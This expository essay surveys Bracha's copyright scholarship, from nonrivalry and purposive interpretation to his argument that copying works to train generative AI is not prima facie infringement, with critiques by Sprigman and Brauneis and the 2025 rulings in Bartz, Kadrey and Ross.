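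A later challenge comes from Stern (2024), in *Intellectual Property and the Myth of Nonrivalry*. In 2015, lawyers for the singer Steven Tyler demanded that Donald Trump stop playing "Dream On" at campaign rallies. The rallies did not prevent Tyler from singing the song, but he and Trump still wanted incompatible things. Stern argues that rivalry should cover such conflicts, just as a conservationist and a developer can be rivals over land that the conservationist does not want to use. Bracha's claim that property in an existing work does only harm leaves out the wishes of people who want the work left unused. But Stern's definition does not settle how much those wishes should count. A novelist may badly want a hostile critic not to quote her, but few people would consider that a reason to stop the critic.

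### Which rule does which job

If copyright should reach only as far as its purpose requires, it matters which doctrine sets each limit. "Not De Minimis" (Bracha 2018) addresses confusion over the maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles, which musicians who sample recordings often rely on. In 2005 one federal appeals court refused to excuse even tiny samples, while in 2016 another excused a horn blast of less than a quarter of a second in Madonna's "Vogue". Bracha argues that the real question is whether the works are substantially similar. Forgiving a trifle implies that the musician did something wrong, whereas finding that she took too little to infringe means that she did nothing wrong.

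In "Redundancy and Anti-Redundancy in Copyright" (2019), Bracha and his Texas colleague John Golden examine overlapping copyright doctrines. For example, the idea/expression distinction and fair use can both keep the functional parts of a computer program free for others to use. Overlap gives a court a second chance to catch a mistake, but it also makes lawsuits longer and can obscure the reason for the result. Assigning the job to one doctrine makes the law clearer but leaves no other doctrine to correct a mistake in applying it.

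### "Pointless IP"

In *Pointless IP* (Yale Law Journal, October 2025), an essay that followed his articles on AI, Bracha extended this concern with purpose to legal reasoning in general. The essay mentions AI only in passing, as a technology that challenges the concepts of art and creation.

Bracha criticizes originalism and textualism, two methods that the Supreme Court increasingly uses. Originalists interpret a law by what it meant at some earlier time, usually when the text was adopted. Textualists look for the meaning in the words alone. Bracha thinks that both methods attract judges because they seem to offer an objective authority at a time when people no longer agree on one. He accuses both of reification, which means treating something that people made and keep changing as if it were a fixed object. He argues that this error does the most damage in intellectual property, because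 competition under capitalism keeps producing new technologies and the law has to keep changing with them. He sees the field as an early warning for the rest of the law.

In *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018), the Supreme Court held that an administrative tribunal, and not only a court, could cancel a patent. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that patents had always been public franchises, which the English Privy Council could revoke. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, arguing that by the founding era Americans regarded a patent as property as secure as a farmer's land. Bracha rejects both accounts on historical grounds. He argues that patents were then changing from privileges into rights and had no settled nature for a judge to discover. When they did become modern property, the Patent Office's examiners were an essential part of the change.

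An originalist could accept all of that history and still keep the method. If early patents were still largely discretionary favours, the history seems to help Thomas. Bracha's deeper objection is that patents in 1790 were too different from modern ones for their treatment at the time to settle anything today.

In Bracha's sketch, the judge would begin with what patents have become, a form of property with fairly secure title and a large administrative component. The judge would then work out what the review procedure is for and why the Constitution reserves some disputes for courts, and decide whether the procedure defeats the purpose of reserving them. Bracha does not say how the case should have been decided.

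One objection to interpreting a law by its purpose is that judges will substitute their own aims for the law's. *Copyright and the Limits of Textualism* (Hemnes, 2022) quotes the textualist argument that only the words "are written down and enacted". Legislators vote on a text, often for different reasons, so a judge who enforces a purpose they never agreed on takes over their role. Bracha recognizes this danger and does not accept that law is simply politics. In his interview with Texas Law, he placed purpose at a level between pure logical form and the immediate policy dispute. A judge would then have to respect the concerns and legal tools of the particular field, which rules out some personal preferences. He could also point out that originalism did not constrain the justices much in *Oil States*, where Thomas and Gorsuch used the same method and reached opposite accounts of the history.

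His answer works best when Congress has stated the purpose. For example, the Copyright Act protects the form of decorative objects but not their "mechanical or utilitarian aspects", and a judge deciding whether the stripes on a cheerleader's uniform qualify can start from that distinction. His answer is less convincing where purposes compete. In the interview, Bracha named economic efficiency, individual rights and social equality as purposes a law might serve, and his work with Syed shows how differently copyright looks under each. He has not explained how a judge should choose between them when the legislature has not chosen.

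## Generative AI and the limits of copyright

A company building a system that writes or draws first copies an enormous number of existing texts or pictures as digital files. Its software splits each text into small units called tokens, finds patterns in how they follow one another, and records those patterns as a long list of numbers, called the model. When a user asks for a story, the system uses these numbers to pick a likely next token, and repeats this until the text is complete. Developers have often copied the training works without asking the owners. By the time Bracha's main article on the subject went to press in 2024, he counted twenty-one active American lawsuits over generative AI and copyright.

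In *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*, Bracha (2024) argues that copying a work for training is not prima facie infringement, so the case should end before fair use comes up. Most people on both sides of these disputes accept that such copying infringes prima facie, and they argue about whether fair use excuses it. A draft was circulating in 2023, and the title plays on Walter Benjamin's essay about art in the age of mechanical reproduction.

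### What a training copy takes

Bracha starts from what he calls the spillovers principle. Copyright covers only expression and gives the owner only limited control over it. Everything else in a work spills over to the public, however valuable it is. Even if Isaac Newton had held the copyright in his *Principia*, he could not have stopped anyone from using its theories, which were the main reason to read it.

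The principle rests partly on Bracha's own earlier work. He returns to the literary property debate, where Justice Willes said that a man who learned from an epic poem how to make epic poems of his own was free to do so. He also relies on his argument about nonrival goods, which implies that the law has no reason to give authors the full value of what they write. Bracha treats the principle as part of copyright's structure and argues that judges should not adjust it from case to case.

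Bracha argues that training generative AI is the same kind of learning as a reader's, because the developer extracts information about how works such as novels are put together. Someone who reads a historical novel about the Napoleonic wars may pick up facts about the campaigns. She may also learn how to write a historical novel, and then publish one that draws readers away from the first. Nobody would say that she had infringed copyright. Training differs in that a computer has to copy the novel to analyse it.

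Bracha calls it a physicalist fallacy to think this difference matters. In his view, a physical copy is relevant to copyright only if it gives somebody access to the expression. A copy that nobody will read is as irrelevant as a book used as a doorstop. He also imagines a lander that prints a poem on the dark side of the moon, reproducing it where nobody will see or enjoy it, even by video.

A bootlegger with a warehouse of unsold books plainly infringes, even though nobody has read those copies either. Bracha answers that the bootlegger's copies are meant for readers, and that copyright would be useless if owners had to prove that somebody had read each one. Training copies are never meant for readers. His exemption therefore depends on the purpose of the copies, and a developer who also let its staff read the files would lose it.

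### Subject matter or fair use

The leading precedent is *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's console without Sega's permission, so it copied and disassembled the code of Sega's games to learn how a cartridge communicates with the console. Copyright does not protect this functional information. The appeals court held that the copying was prima facie infringement under "the plain language of the Act", but that fair use excused it. Later courts reasoned the same way, including the one that approved Google's book scanning.

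Bracha thinks the court reached the right result for the wrong reason. A defendant who relies on fair use bears the burden of proof and can rarely get the case dismissed early. The outcome is hard to predict, and large companies can withstand the uncertainty better than small ones. He points to the dispute between Oracle and Google over parts of the Java programming language. A trial judge ruled in 2012 that copyright did not protect the material. An appeals court reversed him, a jury then found fair use, and the appeals court reversed that too. The Supreme Court ruled for Google on fair use in 2021, but its decision gave little guidance for later cases.

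He also objects that fair use is the wrong concept for a developer that has not used protected expression. It is a last resort for people who have used such expression in a way that would normally infringe.

Bracha's proposal relies on existing doctrine. Courts already filter out the unprotected parts of a work before they ask whether the defendant took too much of the rest. He would have them filter out the training copy entirely, which would leave nothing to compare. A judge who insisted that the copy contained expression could instead use the merger doctrine, which lets people copy expression when they have no other way to reach the unprotected material bound up with it.

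This would require more of judges than Bracha suggests. Courts normally filter out the unprotected parts of the plaintiff's work, such as facts and stock characters, and protect its sentences. Bracha would filter out the sentences too, because of what the defendant plans to do with them, but courts consider the defendant's purpose under the first fair use factor. He anticipates this objection and replies that courts have always considered what the defendant took when testing for infringement. A defendant who wins at this stage, though, has usually taken a premise or some facts, whereas an AI developer copies every word.

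Another obstacle is that Congress defined "copies" broadly enough to include digital files. Bracha accepts that training copies meet this definition, but he argues that this is not enough for infringement, since courts also require substantial similarity, which the statute does not mention either.

### Objections from Sprigman and Brauneis

Christopher Sprigman, a law professor at New York University, reviewed the article for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend recent work. He admired it but suspected that its arguments were "unlikely to convince courts mired in copyright formalism". One reader called the argument wishful thinking, on the grounds that developers obviously make copies.

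Bracha replied under the review on Jotwell. He had never denied that developers make copies. He claimed that the copies don't infringe, for the same reason the film in *Nichols* didn't: the defendant used only unprotected ideas. He added that he was asking what the legal concept of subject matter is for, not making a policy argument about AI. He would later defend this kind of question in "Pointless IP".

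Sprigman's doubt looks sound as a forecast. The *Sega* court relied on the words of the statute, and Bracha complains in "Pointless IP" that the Supreme Court increasingly does the same.

Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, argues in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (2024) that the position is also wrong in principle. He thinks it switches between different meanings of "expression".

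The word can mean the creative choices an author makes, such as the misspellings of the fox who narrates George Saunders's story *Fox 8*. Developers certainly use those choices. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that a model shown many labelled pictures of cups learns the concept of "cup-ness". Brauneis examined the captions in the LAION collections, which supplied the training pictures for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and found thousands of artists' names and terms for styles from baroque to cubist. One of the "cup" pictures is Jacek Yerka's surrealist sketch of a castle in a teacup, which would be of no use to a developer that wanted only the general idea of a cup.

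"Expression" can also mean enough of those choices to make a new work infringe. Models rarely copy that much, but neither do human writers who learn from other people's novels, and the law does not give those writers free copies. They usually pay for what they read, directly or indirectly. Finally, the word can mean the pleasure or other feeling that a work produces in its audience. Machines do differ from people here, because they feel nothing. But Brauneis sees no reason that this should entitle a developer to copy for free, since copyright protects the value of works for educating people as well as for entertaining them. He also doubts that training is equivalent to reading. The law does not restrict reading, on the assumption that readers have human limits, and a training program exceeds those limits.

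Brauneis seriously weakens the comparison with human learning. A student who photocopies a whole novel to study its technique can't defend the copying by saying that technique is free for anyone to use. Bracha can still distinguish her from the AI developer, because she reads the novel and so gets what the author is selling. He can also argue that the choices Brauneis found in the training data become general patterns, which anyone may imitate, once a model has combined them with millions of others. But then his case depends on the fact that no one reads the copies, and the claim that machines merely learn as people do adds little to it.

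### Outputs and artists' styles

The exemption covers training only. If a system produces a picture or text that is substantially similar to a particular work, Bracha accepts that the output may infringe in the ordinary way. The harder question is whether the user, the company that runs the system or the company that trained the model is liable.

Some plaintiffs say that a model is a copy of the works it was trained on. Bracha (2024), in *Generating Derivatives*, compares a model to a spreadsheet of how often certain phrases appear in a group of texts, which describes the texts without containing them. The comparison is harder to maintain when a model has "memorized" a work and can reproduce it. Bracha replies that, unlike a music file, which encodes one song, a model holds combined information about many works and has many lawful uses. That isn't a complete answer, because a disc full of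 lawful files still contains a copy of the one pirated song. But he doesn't need to settle the point, since he limits his claim to systems whose output is not similar to any particular work.

Many artists object to AI outputs that are in their style but match none of their pictures. Bracha denies that such outputs infringe, because copyright attaches to particular works and a style is something an observer puts together from many of them. The features that make up a style are also general enough for courts to treat them as ideas. For example, copyright lets anyone paint in Roy Lichtenstein's comic-book style but restricts copying of his painting *In the Car*.

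Bracha thinks that machines' new ability to imitate a style cheaply does not justify changing copyright law. He argues that copyright exists to deal with copiers who undercut a creator by avoiding the cost of creating the work, and that avoiding that cost explains little of AI's advantage over an artist.

In a hypothetical example, an illustrator spends $10,000 worth of time developing a style and then makes 200 pictures in it, each taking another $500 worth of time. Her cost per picture is $550, including $50 for developing the style. An AI system makes a picture in the same style for $1. Even if the AI company also had to pay the $50, its cost would be only $51 and it would still easily undersell her. Copying the style accounts for only $50 of the $549 gap, and the other $499 comes from a cheaper way of making new pictures.

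If the illustrator made only ten pictures, however, the style would cost her $1,000 per picture, and copying it would account for most of the gap. Bracha says only that AI would keep its advantage "in many cases". His economic argument is weakest for artists who spend years on a style and sell little. For them he has to rely on his other reasons, including his fear that an exception for AI would spread to human artists who borrow from one another.

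Bracha treats false credit as a separate problem. If buyers wrongly believe that the illustrator made the picture, she has a legitimate complaint, but the remedy is a right to accurate attribution, which would not let her stop people from using the style.

### A narrower derivative-work right

Some plaintiffs also argue that a model, or everything it produces, is a derivative work because it is "based upon" the works in the training data. In November 2023 the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over Meta's language models, called the claim about the model "nonsensical".

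Bracha agrees, and he worries that the claim would let owners evade every other limit on copyright. Suppose a system produces a picture of two soccer players chasing a ball. The picture shares general patterns with many photographs in the training data, and on the plaintiffs' theory the photographer of each one could claim it. He argues that courts can avoid this by applying two requirements already in the case law. A derivative work must contain expression from the original and be substantially similar to it.

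Those requirements make it unclear what the derivative-work right adds to the basic right against copying. Bracha proposes treating it as a right over adaptations, meaning versions that present the whole work, or a main part of it, in a new medium. His model case is translation, where language counts as the medium. Someone who pastes a copyrighted poem into a chatbot and gets a translation has made an adaptation. So has someone who asks for the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody" in French, if the system produces a close translation of English lyrics from its training data.

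He again draws on his earlier work, citing *Owning Ideas* for the right's growth from a time when even a translation might not infringe, and his articles with Syed for the weakness of its economic justification. Income from spin-offs seldom determines whether a work can cover its costs, because a successful film usually recovers them without toy sales and few people want toys from an unsuccessful one.

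The definition does not fit the statute as neatly as Bracha claims. He says all the examples Congress listed "easily fit the mold" unless read very broadly. But the list includes abridgments and condensations, and a shortened novel is normally still a novel in the same language. It could infringe as a reproduction, but then Congress's list combines the two rights he wants to keep separate.

### Three worries that copyright cannot answer

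Bracha suspects that fears about AI in general motivate many of these claims, and he takes them seriously. One fear is that illustrators, script writers, sound engineers and others will lose their livelihoods. Another is that people will have fewer chances to do creative work, which is valuable to them apart from the income. He adds that people acquire the taste for such work by doing it, so a generation with few opportunities might not know what it had missed. Bracha also worries about where the next Impressionism or hip-hop would come from if machines took over most of the work within existing genres. This last worry assumes that AI will keep working within established patterns, which may not remain true.

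Bracha argues that copyright is the wrong tool for these problems. It is designed to deal with cheap copying. The new problem is that machines can cheaply make works that differ from existing ones, and copyright could address it only by making AI more expensive for everybody. He compares that approach to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. He suggests instead regulating or taxing generative AI and supporting human creativity directly. The aims would include fair sources of basic income and more opportunities for creative work.

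Bracha leaves the design of these measures for another occasion. An illustrator losing commissions now could fairly object that she can already sue for infringement, while nobody has enacted the tax. He would reply that suing won't help her much. Training sets contain so many works by so many owners that he expects a duty to license them to block a lot of development and bring in little money.

### The first rulings on training

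Courts have so far relied on fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in the same California district ruled on the training of language models with copyrighted books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. In *Training on Trial*, a 2026 article on the two decisions, the copyright lawyer Barbara Bruni reports that both judges found training on lawfully acquired books to be fair use, and shows how far apart they were on other points.

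In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic's use of pirated books, and the company later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria did not treat the source of the books as decisive. Under Bracha's theory, the source of a copy used only for training should not matter to copyright, but this reasoning would not apply to a permanent library of pirated books that people could read.

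The judges also disagreed about competition. Under the theory of market dilution, AI harms authors by flooding the market with new books and reducing demand for theirs. When the authors in *Bartz* raised it, Alsup rejected it as too speculative and stressed that they had not alleged that any output was substantially similar to their books. Chhabria took the theory seriously in *Kadrey* but found too little evidence of dilution. According to Bruni, he suggested that authors with better evidence might win. Chhabria's theory brings Bracha's worry about livelihoods into copyright law, but Bracha had argued that competition from new and different works is no more a copyright harm than competition from a novelist who has read her rivals. The two rulings came within days of each other, and the conflict between them also supports Bracha's complaint that fair use is unpredictable.

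In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a federal court in Delaware ruled against the developer in February 2025. Ross had used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database, to build a competing legal search tool with machine learning. The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's copying was not fair use. Bruni explains that the court gave particular weight to Ross's product being a substitute for Westlaw. Ross's tool was not generative. It showed users judicial opinions, not the headnotes, so the case comes close to the kind of copying that Bracha says should not infringe at all. A federal appeals court agreed in June 2025 to review both parts of the ruling.

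When Bracha set AI aside that December, he told Texas Law that training was more contested than a chatbot's repeating a copyrighted poem.
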